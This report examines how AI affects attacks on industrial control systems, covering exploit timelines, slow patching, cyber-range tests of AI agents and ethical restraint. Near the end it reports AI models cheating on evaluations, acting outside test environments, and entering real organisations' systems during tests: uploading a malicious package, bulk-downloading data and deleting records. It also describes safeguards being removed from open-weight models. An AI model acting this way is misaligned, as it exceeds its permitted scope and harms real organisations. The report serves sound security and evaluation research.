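Garrity's median for the first half of the year was far longer, at 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. The two companies tracked different sets of flaws. Rapid7 followed 43 flaws rated high or critical, 34 of which required neither a password nor any action by the victim. VulnCheck included every flaw that attackers were newly known to be using, and attackers start using some flaws years after publication.

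It is harder to say how much of the speed comes from AI. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) gives the best evidence of a change. Google counted 141 flaws that had been both published and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025. The monthly rate rose by about two-thirds. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that the researchers attribute the increase to faster use of published, high-risk flaws rather than new zero-days.

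They also suggest that this is because a fix reveals roughly where the flaw was, and analysing it with AI may take less effort than searching for a new flaw. In one case, an AI research agent found a serious flaw in a company's remote-access software. One group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of publication, and five more groups were doing so within a week.

AI can sometimes find a software flaw from a hint. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose AI agents found a flaw from only a rough idea of what it involved, before the public fix was out. Developers usually discuss a flaw privately until they have a fix, but that practice works less well if a rumour is enough for an AI to find the flaw.

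Other data point to a smaller change. Garrity found that attackers began using about 200 flaws within a month of publication in the first half of 2026, almost the same number as in 2024 and 2025. Rapid7 found AI playing a working part in only 8% of the threat reports it tracked. Its head of intelligence, Christiaan Beek, told Pogorelec that company boards often confuse a real surge in AI-driven discovery of flaws with a surge in exploitation, which "hasn’t materialized". The 8% is probably too low, because victims can rarely tell whether an attacker used AI. Still, much of the evidence for faster attacks is consistent with the view that skilled people were already quick.

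### Why plants patch slowly

Most organisations are much slower than attackers. Using data from February 2026, the ratings company Moody's found that organisations in general took a median of 87 days to fix flaws that attackers were known to be using, and 107 days to fix other flaws, Poireault reports. The telecoms company Verizon found that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, according to eSecurity Planet's *2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026).

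Plants have extra reasons to delay updates. An office computer can be restarted when nobody is using it, but a controller stops running its program while it restarts, so someone may have to operate the pump it controls by hand or shut the pump down. Many sites therefore save updates for planned maintenance periods. If a plant has one such period a year and fixes are released at random times, the average delay is six months, even if nobody makes a mistake.

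Engineers also need to test an update before relying on it. In their August advisory on Siemens controllers, the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA urge owners to install security fixes as soon as possible, but to test every update on a separate system first and check that it works with other suppliers' equipment. A large power company may keep spare controllers for this, but a small water utility may have only one controller, which is already running the town's pumps.

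The age of industrial equipment makes the problem worse. Companies replace office computers every few years, but industrial equipment can stay in service for decades, sometimes after its manufacturer has stopped publishing fixes. Replacing a working controller may mean rewiring a cabinet, rewriting the program and testing the whole process again. Money is also an obstacle. Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency tried to require basic security measures at water utilities but withdrew the policy after states and industry groups challenged it in court.

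Slow patching also affects the argument about AI. Suppose organisations install a fix at a rate that halves the share still vulnerable every 87 days, the Moody's median. After *t* days, the share is 0.5^(*t*/87). The last column repeats the calculation for a group of plants with an invented median of one year.

| Attack starts after publication | Still vulnerable, 87-day median | Still vulnerable, one-year median |
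|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 98% | 99% |
| 30 days | 79% | 94% |
| 80 days | 53% | 86% |

In the first group, an attacker who starts after three days instead of 80 finds nearly twice as many vulnerable organisations. Among the slow plants, starting that early raises the vulnerable share by only 13 percentage points. Attackers have long had plenty of time to use old flaws in industrial equipment. If AI makes a large difference there, it will probably be much more by letting more people use those flaws than by letting the same people use them sooner.

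Utilities can protect a controller without waiting for a patch by taking it off the public internet and limiting who can connect to it. These steps also help against attackers who need no software flaw. But the agencies warn that owners may not know a controller is exposed, because an outside contractor may have set up the remote access.

### Understanding industrial equipment

The US agencies were referring specifically to industrial controllers when they claimed that AI dramatically reduces the expertise and time an attacker needs. Brian Proctor, who tests such systems, agrees. He told Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools*, that AI helps someone who could not have written a working script get from a published flaw to one faster, and that the barrier is now time rather than expertise.

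Experts who spoke to Axios made more modest claims. Markus Mueller of Nozomi Networks said that attackers might once have had to obtain a device or study its technical manuals to target it successfully. Diana Kelley of Noma Security said AI lowers the time, cost and expertise needed to exploit existing weaknesses, which suggests that it is not fundamentally changing how hackers get in.

The two camps disagree mainly about how much this matters, which depends on what was holding attackers back. If hundreds of groups wanted to attack water plants and lacked only the ability to write a script for a controller, making such scripts easy to produce would lead to many more attacks. It would change little if only a few groups wanted to attack and they had already learned to write the scripts.

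The evidence is mixed. The Monterrey intruder lacked industrial knowledge and got some from Claude. CyberAv3ngers built up its own knowledge over years, and investigators have not shown that it used AI in its 2026 campaign.

The agencies' claim is plausible even without measurements, because models write ordinary software very well and the manuals for common controllers are public. But an attacker needs more than a working script.

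### What a manual leaves out

A manufacturer writes one manual for all of a controller's customers. The manual covers how many devices the controller can connect to, how to program it and how it stores numbers, but it cannot cover what a particular customer did with the controller.

An AI model that had memorised a pump controller's manual would still lack the details of how a particular site uses it. Suppose two towns buy the same controller. In the first, engineers connect it to a pump that fills a reservoir on a hill, and set the pump to start when the water falls to 3 metres and stop at 5. In the second, the controller runs three smaller pumps in turn so that they wear evenly, and a separate mechanical switch stops all three if a tank gets too full. An operator there also compares the reading on the screen with a gauge on the tank at six every morning.

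The missing facts fall into three groups. The wiring determines which physical device responds to a command. The settings determine what counts as normal, such as the water level at which a pump starts. The procedures determine how staff respond when something looks wrong, and may exist only as habits that new employees learn from experienced ones. Even the plant's own drawings can be out of date if someone moved a cable during a repair years ago.

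Attackers can learn some of this once they are inside. The agencies say attackers targeting Siemens controllers are reading data from the devices to understand particular sites. Human attackers have needed specialists to interpret what they find, but AI could speed this up considerably. A model can read thousands of stolen documents in an afternoon, translate engineers' abbreviations and suggest what each part of a program does.

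But the model can only work with what the attacker has collected, and it may guess wrong. If a program refers to "P3", the model might reasonably take this to mean the third pump when it means a pressure sensor. An engineer at the plant can check the equipment in person, while a remote attacker can test the guess by changing something, which risks alerting the staff, or act on it without confirming it.

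These details matter less to someone who only wants to switch equipment off than to someone who wants a precise effect.

### Who gains most?

AI might help novices most, because they have the most to learn, or skilled teams, because they know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer. The largest published study of real attackers partly supports the first possibility. Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Over that year, attackers shifted from using AI to get into a network towards using it once inside, for instance to find valid user accounts. Such work used to require technical knowledge, and Anthropic concluded that AI can now do it for less sophisticated attackers.

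The company shared some of the data with Verizon, which found that rare techniques made up less than 2.5% of what attackers did with AI. According to TechTarget, attackers often use AI to automate and scale well-known methods rather than create new ones. This supports the experts who say AI mainly makes existing weaknesses easier to exploit. It is also consistent with the idea that novices gain a lot, since an old, well-documented method can still be too hard for a beginner.

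The study covers only people whom Anthropic caught, and careful professionals are more likely to avoid detection or to run a model on their own machines. It also has no comparison group, so it cannot show what the same people would have achieved without AI. A controlled experiment could test this by giving the same tasks to beginners and experts, letting half of each group use AI, and comparing the results. The tasks would need to include industrial equipment, because someone who can use AI to break into an office network may still not know what to do with a pump.

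Whether AI helps novices or experts more depends on how one measures the gain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI raises a novice's chance of breaking into a utility from zero to 5%, and an expert's from 50% to 90%. Each expert gains far more. But if 1,000 novices and 20 experts each make one attempt, AI adds about 50 successful break-ins by novices and only about eight by experts. A country worried about frequent small disruptions should focus more on novices, and one worried about a coordinated blackout should focus more on experts.

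AI has probably not removed the advantage that skilled teams have in attacking industrial equipment. The researchers who used Claude Opus 4.6 to write attack code for a controller had to steer it out of several dead ends. A beginner might not have noticed that the model was stuck.

Better models will need less steering, so this advantage should shrink. Knowledge of the individual plant will spread more slowly. An experienced team can buy the same equipment, build a copy of part of the plant and practise on it, as the attackers in Ukraine probably did in 2015. A novice with a very good model can have that equipment explained in minutes, but still has to find out how a particular town uses it.

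## What can AI agents do in simulated industrial networks?

Researchers can't safely let an AI agent attack a working water plant, so they test agents on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where people can try out attacks and defences. Some ranges include real equipment. The National Laboratory of the Rockies (2026), a US government research centre, runs one for the energy sector that combines grid-scale hardware with simulation, so companies can test new protections without touching live systems.

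The UK's AISI has published the most detailed results for AI agents. One of its test ranges is modelled on a company's office network and another on an industrial control system.

### Why use a range instead of puzzles?

Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of AISI's expert-level puzzles in April 2026, but each of those puzzles tests a single skill. AISI points out that a real attacker has to link dozens of steps across many machines, which takes human experts hours, days or weeks. An agent on a range, or simulated network, has to keep track of what it has found, decide what to try next and recover from its mistakes.

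Small weaknesses add up over a long attack. Suppose an agent has the same chance of getting through each of 32 steps and cannot retry a step that fails:

| Chance of getting through each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 96% | 27% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

An agent that succeeds at 90% of steps would score well on puzzles but almost never finish the attack. Raising an agent's success rate per step from 96% to 98% nearly doubles the share of attacks it finishes, though it would barely change a puzzle score. This calculation is crude, because real steps differ in difficulty and agents can usually retry them, but it helps explain why range results can change so much within a few months.

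### Attacks on a simulated office network

The newest model with published results on long attacks is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, reports that the model had an average success rate of 59% on ten multi-stage attack scenarios, compared with 27% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of the ten scenarios at least once. None of the scenarios was specifically a test of industrial equipment.

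AISI's office-network range, "The Last Ones", has a longer public record. The range has about 20 machines in four separate parts of a network. The agent starts with a foothold inside, and the attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

In July 2026, AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack once. The most capable US models reached step 28.5 on average, and the best of them completed the attack in six or seven attempts out of ten.

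| Model | Reported | Average step reached, out of 32 | Complete runs out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most capable US models | July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 or 7 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 17 | 1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | Not given | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | Not given | 3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 16 | 0 |

No model had completed the attack before April. Kimi K3 did it about three months later, and Moonshot had announced that it would let anyone download the model by the end of July. Kimi K3 succeeded only once and is far less reliable than the best US models. But attackers who run the model themselves can keep trying after repeated failures if nobody notices.

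Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. If a model succeeds in three of ten, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. For six of ten, it runs from 26% to 88%. The two versions of Mythos Preview could therefore be closer in ability than their scores suggest. The rise in the average step reached, from 16 to 22 to 28.5, is harder to attribute to chance.

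### Attacks on a simulated industrial control system

AISI's industrial range, "Cooling Tower", has only seven steps, according to the news site The Decoder, but models took longer to complete it. Mythos Preview failed to finish it in April 2026, but it got stuck in the office-network part of the range, so AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also stalled before it reached the control system.

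AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in May, a newer version of Mythos Preview became the first model to complete Cooling Tower, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI noted that large jumps in ability do not always require a new model release.

The April results resemble the Monterrey intrusion, where Claude recognised the industrial gateway but could not get past its password. In both cases the models failed before they could act on the equipment. The May result is more informative about industrial systems because, in three of the ten runs, the agent got through the office network and then completed the industrial part without help. AISI does not say where the other seven runs failed, so the agent may have struggled with the industrial controls or again with the office network.

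AISI's July figures cover only The Last Ones, and models have improved since May. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, describes the model as having the strongest overall cyber abilities of any the company had released. A model of that generation would probably complete Cooling Tower more often than three times in ten.

### How fast are agents improving?

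AISI estimates the rate of improvement from a larger set of narrow tasks, such as taking a program apart to see how it works or breaking into a web application, because it has too few ranges to use for this. It rates each task by the time a human expert would need, then works out how long a task each model can complete 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. That figure measures the difficulty of the task, and the model itself might take much more or less time.

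In November 2025, AISI estimated that this task length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Over a year, one-hour tasks would grow to just under three hours at the earlier rate and nearly six hours at the later one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. In May, AISI could not tell whether their results marked a faster trend or a one-off jump.

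For this estimate, AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. Only six tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the tasks can no longer measure the best models' limits.

Still, the estimate doesn't depend on any one model. Leaving out any single model keeps the pre-Mythos figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Results from METR, a research non-profit that runs similar tests on software engineering, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months. It is fairly safe to say that AI's hacking ability has been doubling every few months. The narrow tasks do not measure the ability to manipulate a pump or a breaker, so it is unknown whether that ability is growing as quickly.

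### The Dragos contest

In October 2025, Dragos, the company that investigated the Monterrey intrusion, ran a 48-hour industrial security contest with 34 scored puzzles. More than 1,000 teams took part, including CAI, an AI system made by the Spanish company Alias Robotics.

In *Cybersecurity AI in OT*, Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025) describe how it performed. They work for Alias Robotics, so they have an interest in presenting their system well, but they took the scores from the official leaderboard. The scores below leave out deductions for using hints.

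| Hours into the contest | CAI | Best human team at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,100 | 2,900 |
| 7 | 11,700 | 10,900 |
| 8 | 13,300 | 11,700 |
| 10 | 15,100 | 15,900 |
| 24 | 18,900 | 18,900 |
| 48 | 18,900 (stopped at hour 24) | 19,900 |

CAI started behind the fastest teams, partly because people had to fetch each puzzle and submit each answer for it. These steps took up a larger share of the time on short puzzles. CAI took the lead at around hour seven, but a human team was ahead again by hour ten. CAI solved its last puzzle after about 20 hours, and its developers stopped it at hour 24. It finished sixth, with 32 puzzles solved. The top three teams, all human, each solved 33.

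Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues emphasise that CAI reached 10,000 points 37% faster than the average of the top five human teams. One of those five took more than 20 hours, which made the average much slower. The fastest human team reached 10,000 points only about ten minutes after CAI, a difference of 3%. The comparison supports the claim that an AI system could keep up with very good human teams in 2025, but not that it was far ahead of them.

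It is less clear why CAI slowed down. Its developers say they had planned to limit the run to 24 hours, and that the remaining puzzles needed specialist knowledge or creativity it lacked. It had little left to win by then, with only two puzzles remaining. One was never solved by any team, and only the top three teams solved the other, a hardware puzzle worth 1,000 points. CAI tried both and failed, even with human help. But it had slowed well before that, scoring 13,300 points in the first eight hours and only 5,600 in the next 12. The developers say they paused some of its work during that period, so the drop isn't a reliable measure of its limits.

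The developers also gave CAI small hints, let it use every hint the organisers offered, and sometimes added other companies' AI models. Its result is therefore better evidence of what people and AI can do together than of what an agent can do alone.

CAI earned nearly two-thirds of its points by examining digital evidence, recorded network traffic and unfamiliar programs. Defenders do this kind of work after an attack, but an attacker could use the same skills to work out what a stolen control program does. The puzzles were prepared in advance, and each was meant to have an answer. CAI did not have to stay hidden in a working plant or change how the plant ran.

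### What the tests leave out

None of the four AI tests in this table combined active defenders with real industrial equipment. The last row describes an exercise for human teams.

| Test | Defenders and alarms | Equipment |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | No active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts | Simulated office network |
| Cooling Tower | No active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts | Simulated industrial control system |
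| Dragos contest, 2025 | None; fixed puzzles | Files, recorded traffic and hardware puzzles |
| AISI's test on a copy of its own research platform | The platform's real detection systems and defences | Cloud computers |
| Exercise at NATO's cyber defence centre | Human teams defending the network | Nearly 70 physical industrial devices |

In the NATO exercise, for which SANS built the industrial equipment, the defending teams have to keep a power generation system running. A wrong command can have physical consequences, and the teams can't simply restart everything. An agent in a simulation loses at most some time if it sends a wrong command.

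Alarms alone could change the results considerably. Suppose an agent completes all 32 steps of The Last Ones six times in ten when nobody is watching, and each step carries the same independent risk, *a*, of an alert that leads staff to stop the attack. The agent's chance of finishing is then 0.6 × (1 − *a*)^32.

| Risk of being stopped at each step | Chance of completing the attack |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
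| 1% | 43% |
| 5% | 12% |
| 10% | 2% |

The risks in these simulated networks are invented, and an alert helps only if somebody acts on it before the agent finishes. Volunteers at DIVD, a Dutch institute, took 19 hours to mount a first response, which gave the agents plenty of time. An agent might also choose quieter methods if it knew that alarms mattered. The simulations do not reward stealth, so they give little idea of how stealthy an agent could be.

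The ranges have no defenders, so they are a poor model of a large power company with a security team on duty day and night, and are closer to a small water utility where nobody monitors the network. Utilities whose controllers are exposed to the internet are easier targets than either range.

AISI has begun to test models against working defences. Its engineers had several models look for weaknesses in a copy of AISI's own research platform, with the same detection systems as the original. AISI reports that all of the models found problems worth fixing. However, finding a weakness in a defended system is only one part of an attack, and the test used a cloud platform, which has no industrial equipment such as pumps.

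A range's designers also build in a route for the attacker. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* says that tests with known solutions are easy to repeat but are limited to weaknesses that somebody planted or documented. An agent on such a range never has to determine whether an attack is possible. A real network may have no route at all, or one that no designer would have thought of.

Irregular therefore also tests models on real software and devices with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra achieved its goal in 86 of 226 such tasks, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra solved none of the tasks in the hardest group and did not succeed against any fully hardened target. Irregular still concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems if attackers used it.

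Both AISI ranges assume that the attacker is already inside the network, so their success rates leave out the chance of getting in. If an agent had a 20% chance of entering a company's network and a 60% chance of taking it over afterwards, it would complete the whole attack 12% of the time. The 20% is invented, and the real chance would vary greatly between companies.

For the July comparison, UK AISI and CAISI switched off the safeguards on the US models so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. An attacker with an ordinary account would face those safeguards. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

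The scores may also partly reflect cheating. AISI found cheating in all its cyber evaluations, and The Decoder reports that some models searched the internet for solutions. A few agents even acted outside their test environments.

### Why the tests may understate what agents can do

AISI limits how much computing an agent can use in each test, but real attackers can choose their own limits. On the ranges, the limit is 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached that limit, and AISI expects it would have got further with more tokens.

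The token limit can determine whether a model succeeds. No tested model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, according to The Decoder. Models solved about 8% of AISI's narrow tasks only after AISI raised the limit. The doubling estimate uses a much lower limit of 2.5 million tokens to keep models comparable over time, which AISI says understates what they can do. Without that limit, the best models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate the length of task they can handle.

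The computing for each attempt costs a modest amount. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a full 100-million-token run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, so an attacker could make 100 attempts for about $8,500. A run cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model when AISI tested it. The cheapest model in the comparison, DeepSeek V4-Pro, cost an estimated $1.19 a run but made less progress than the others.

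These prices include failed runs as well as successful ones, but exclude the cost of getting into a real network and learning how a particular plant works. At these prices, computing would probably be a small part of the cost of attacking a network as small as The Last Ones.

AISI also uses fairly simple software to connect the models to their tools. Better software, like what Pacific Northwest National Laboratory built for its simulated water plant, would probably raise the scores.

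Agents on the ranges also have to work alone, while most known attackers supervise theirs. When an agent gets stuck, AISI cannot always tell whether it lacks the hacking skill for a step or has lost track of a long plan. Either way, a person might get it moving again with a short instruction. Someone who knew office networks well might have got Mythos Preview past the point where it stalled in Cooling Tower, a month before a newer version got past it alone.

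## Does using AI weaken ethical restraint?

A person who supervises attacking agents can help them when they get stuck, but can also call them off. As AI takes over more of an attack, there are fewer moments when anyone might do so. The worry about restraint combines four claims that are easier to judge separately:

- AI puts distance between attackers and the people they harm.
- An attack needs fewer people, so fewer people might refuse, hesitate or tell someone.
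- An AI model has no scruples of its own and will do what a person might not.
- An AI agent may do harm that nobody ordered.

Attackers' distance from the harm, smaller teams and models that follow harmful instructions matter only if the attackers would otherwise have held back. Even when attackers show restraint, an AI system can cause harm that nobody ordered.

### Distance from the victim

The claim that AI distances attackers from their victims goes back at least to *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), in which Miles Brundage and colleagues argued that automating a task lets attackers stay anonymous and feel further removed from the people they affect. Someone who kills with an autonomous weapon, for example, need not go to the scene or look at the victim. An attacker who expects to feel less guilt and face less risk of being caught may be more willing to attack.

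Brundage and colleagues based the psychological part of their argument on military drones. Drone operators are far from their targets, but they still watch them and fire the weapon, and many develop post-traumatic stress. Brundage and colleagues reasoned that if AI did the watching and firing, attackers might feel very differently about what they do.

Hackers rarely see the people they harm. Those who cut power in Ukraine in 2015 opened the breakers remotely and could not see the homes that went dark. But they still decided to open each breaker, and an AI agent can take over those decisions. AI therefore mainly distances hackers from the act itself, since they were already distant from their victims.

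There is good evidence that AI can distance operators from the systems they attack. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes criminals who give the AI a general goal, such as using a stolen password to retrieve data, and leave it to examine the network, write and run scripts, and report back. The operator may often not understand the victim's systems. One Chinese-speaking group had tools that kept collecting intelligence and looking for vulnerabilities while the group was away. An operator who doesn't know what a server does can't weigh the harm of switching it off. But Anthropic could not observe what these people would have done without AI, so it is unclear whether the distance made any of them more willing to cause harm.

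AI's effect on attackers' anonymity is also uncertain. AI-written code shows fewer of the coding habits that can identify an attacker, but AI agents keep detailed records. Investigators reconstructed the Monterrey intrusion from the attacker's prompts.

### How much restraint do human attackers show?

AI can only weaken restraint that already exists, and some criminal groups have claimed to have limits. In May 2021, the US company Colonial Pipeline shut down its fuel pipeline after an attack with ransomware, which scrambles a victim's files so that the attacker can charge for unlocking them. Three days later, DarkSide, the gang that made the ransomware, posted a statement. "Our goal is to make money, and not creating problems for society," it wrote (Croft, 2021, *Ransomware gangs show their growing reach after U.S. pipeline is shut down*). It promised to start checking every company that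 its partners wanted to attack.

The gang had selfish reasons to make that promise. Andrei Barysevich of Gemini Advisory, a firm that tracks fraud, told Croft that six or seven government agencies were investigating DarkSide. He thought the attackers probably did not understand what Colonial did or how much disruption they would cause. Experts saw the statement as a sign that the scheme had gone wrong, according to Insurance Journal's *Colonial Pipeline Ransomware Attackers Say They Seek Cash, Not Chaos* (2021).

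DarkSide also put distance between itself and its victims without using AI, by licensing its tools to partners. By its own account, it began vetting the partners' targets only after the pipeline had stopped.

Leaked chats show how members of the ransomware gang Black Basta discussed their May 2024 attack on Ascension, an American health system with 140 hospitals. A member called "tinker" shared a post by a doctor who had needed six hours to move a patient to palliative care and get a morphine prescription. According to SecurityWeek's *Black Basta Leak Offers Glimpse Into Group's Inner Workings* (2025), tinker warned that the authorities would treat a death as terrorism, and did not want to go to hell if a child with a heart defect died. The gang's apparent leader, "gg", was worried about the FBI.

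Tinker had suggested unlocking the hospitals' systems for free but demanding a ransom, perhaps close to $100 million, for the stolen data. The gang eventually gave Ascension the means to unlock its files and offered proof that it had deleted the data, apparently without being paid.

It is hard to tell from these messages whether the gang members felt guilt or fear, and SecurityWeek cautions that some of the messages may be sarcastic. Whatever their motives, members of the gang learned what they had done to patients and changed course. Someone running dozens of intrusions through AI agents might never read a post like the doctor's.

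The same people had shown little concern before the attack. According to the security company eSentire, when a colleague asked gg whether it bothered him that a Catholic healthcare target was a church, he answered "No". In a negotiation with another healthcare provider, the gang acknowledged that ambulances had been diverted and operations cancelled, said this had not been its goal, and demanded payment anyway.

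State hacking teams have deliberately cut off power to civilians, as in Ukraine. Officers acting on orders may not feel the decision is theirs. Fear of retaliation is probably a stronger restraint on states than the scruples of individual hackers. Paul Nakasone, the former head of the National Security Agency, told Axios that states know the United States would respond to a direct attack, possibly outside cyberspace as well. AI would weaken that fear only if it made attackers harder to identify, or if they believed it did.

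### Fewer people who might object

At Black Basta, tinker had to persuade colleagues, whereas someone working alone with AI agents has no colleagues who might object. Anthropic found that a political activist, several criminals and a state espionage operator had each sustained campaigns against multiple victims that, a year earlier, would have required many skilled people.

A smaller team also has fewer potential informers. If each member had a 2% chance of refusing to take part or informing on the others, the chance that at least one would do so would be 33% in a team of 20, 6% in a team of three, and 2% for one person. The 2% is invented, and the calculation assumes that members decide independently. Real gangs recruit people who are unlikely to object and can often replace someone who leaves.

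Members sometimes turn on their group. A Ukrainian affiliate of the ransomware gang Conti, upset by Russia's invasion, leaked its chats, according to The Record. The person who leaked Black Basta's messages claimed to be punishing the gang for attacking Russian banks, though it is not clear whether the leaker was an insider, according to PYMNTS's *Ransomware Group Black Basta’s Internal Communications Leaked Online*. Neither leaker is known to have objected to attacks on hospitals or utilities. US agencies had already found that Black Basta had attacked 500 organisations across 12 of the 16 sectors the government considers critical infrastructure.

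However, the provider of a commercial AI model may notice and report a plan that every member of a gang would have kept secret. Anthropic shared what it learned from these cases with the authorities and other companies.

### Experiments on delegating dishonesty

The most relevant experiments on delegation involve cheating for a few cents. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), all participants saw the same ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported. Reporting the rolls honestly earned 35 cents, while reporting ten sixes earned 60 cents.

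In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a simple program do it, using one of three methods to instruct it:

| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Told the program what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Chose the example data used to train the program | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

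In a second study, with 801 people, those offered a program could choose whether to use it. About half did, and their honesty rates were very similar.

Köbis and colleagues argue that people avoid cheating partly because they don't want to see themselves as dishonest. Someone who tells a program to report a six whenever the die shows a one has to spell out the lie, while turning a dial towards profit lets them leave the details to the program. Another possible explanation is that participants took the dial's profit setting as a sign that cheating was acceptable. The researchers got similar results with different labels, but those labels also mentioned profit.

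The third study was closer to the way attackers use AI, because its 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human agents and AI models. Participants classified about a quarter of their own instructions as asking for some cheating. That is similar to the share when people had to write explicit rules, and far below the share when they used the dial. There was no clear evidence that people asked for more cheating from models than from other people. In a fourth study, participants had to declare income for a tax that went to the Red Cross. On average, they intended models to declare 83% of the income and human agents 85%.

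The models were more likely than people to follow instructions to cheat as much as possible. Human agents carried out only about 25 to 40% of these instructions, even though refusing cost them money. The models carried out about 60% in the tax task and about 95% in the die-roll task. The four models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all now old. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of each instruction reduced the cheating most. General reminders about honesty were less effective.

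These experiments tested small-stakes cheating, not hacking. The participants were Americans recruited online, and almost all of them were honest when they acted alone. Someone breaking into a water utility has already decided to commit a crime, so delegation may make less difference to their conscience. Higher stakes could also make people more careful, so someone who would lie for 25 cents might still balk at cutting off a town's water.

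The results may apply best to attackers who would not have targeted industrial equipment on their own but do so when an agent suggests it, as the Monterrey intruder did.

Other experiments on people and machines have had mixed results. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes a game in which group members must contribute enough money to avoid a shared loss. Delegating to artificial agents made people more cooperative. But the same paper cites earlier work in which people cheated about three times as much when dealing with a machine as with a person. Cooperating in the game also protects a player's own money, whereas attackers usually lose nothing when a victim suffers.

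### Do AI models refuse?

A model that tends to follow dishonest instructions may still refuse to help with some crimes. Developers train commercial models to refuse requests for help with attacks, add filters to catch what the training misses, and ban users who break the rules. A refusal deprives the attacker of the model's help whether or not the model has anything like a conscience.

Attackers have still got a lot of help from AI. In the Monterrey case, Claude objected at first, then complied. The users in Anthropic's September report included suspected state spies and extortionists. One activist used access stolen from paying customers to run a month-long campaign against European political organisations. Criminals targeting an energy company claimed they could remotely control the charging current of electric-car chargers in customers' homes, though Anthropic does not report that they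 tried.

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they are not typical of misuse. They also can't show how many attackers gave up after a refusal. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, which have stronger safeguards. That is encouraging, but Mythos also had far fewer users than the company's other models.

Providers cannot oversee how open-weight models are used, and users can remove the models' safeguards, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes. Attackers who lack the skill to remove safeguards can buy altered models on underground markets, according to Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026).

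This mattered less when open-weight models were further behind. AISI measured a gap of four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months in its earlier tests. The national security publication Lawfare argued in June that attackers could not simply prompt an open-weight model to run a fully automated campaign, and that these models mainly sped up experts' work. That limit has probably weakened since, as the spread of ARTEX suggests.

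If the gap stays at four to seven months, a refusal by the best commercial models delays determined attackers by about that long. Utilities could use the delay to take exposed controllers off the internet, which needs no new technology. The delay helps a utility much less if it needs years to replace its equipment.

### Harm that nobody ordered

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, during an internal test of their hacking skills. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally refuse such work, according to ORF Middle East (2026). Anthropic and AISI soon reported similar incidents. Anthropic (2026) examined four of them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, and AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes another. The test conditions matter a great deal in judging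 what happened:

| | Anthropic's four incidents | AISI's incident |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Find secret information on a fictional target | Solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network |
| Internet access | Open by mistake; the instructions said there was none | Open on purpose |
| Filters against hacking | Off | Off |
| Limits in the instructions | Nothing about which systems were in scope | No specific ban on misusing the internet or deceiving people |
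| Test runs involved | Seven | 10 of 122 |
| Result | Models entered real organisations' systems | 19 out-of-scope actions; AISI found no resulting harm |

In the case that concerned Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a real security company's database.

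Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company with a name similar to that of its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed the company was part of the exercise, then downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An unreleased research model broke into outside accounts and stopped when it worked out that they were real. That may have been luck, because the model usually carried on when Anthropic reran the test from an earlier point. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

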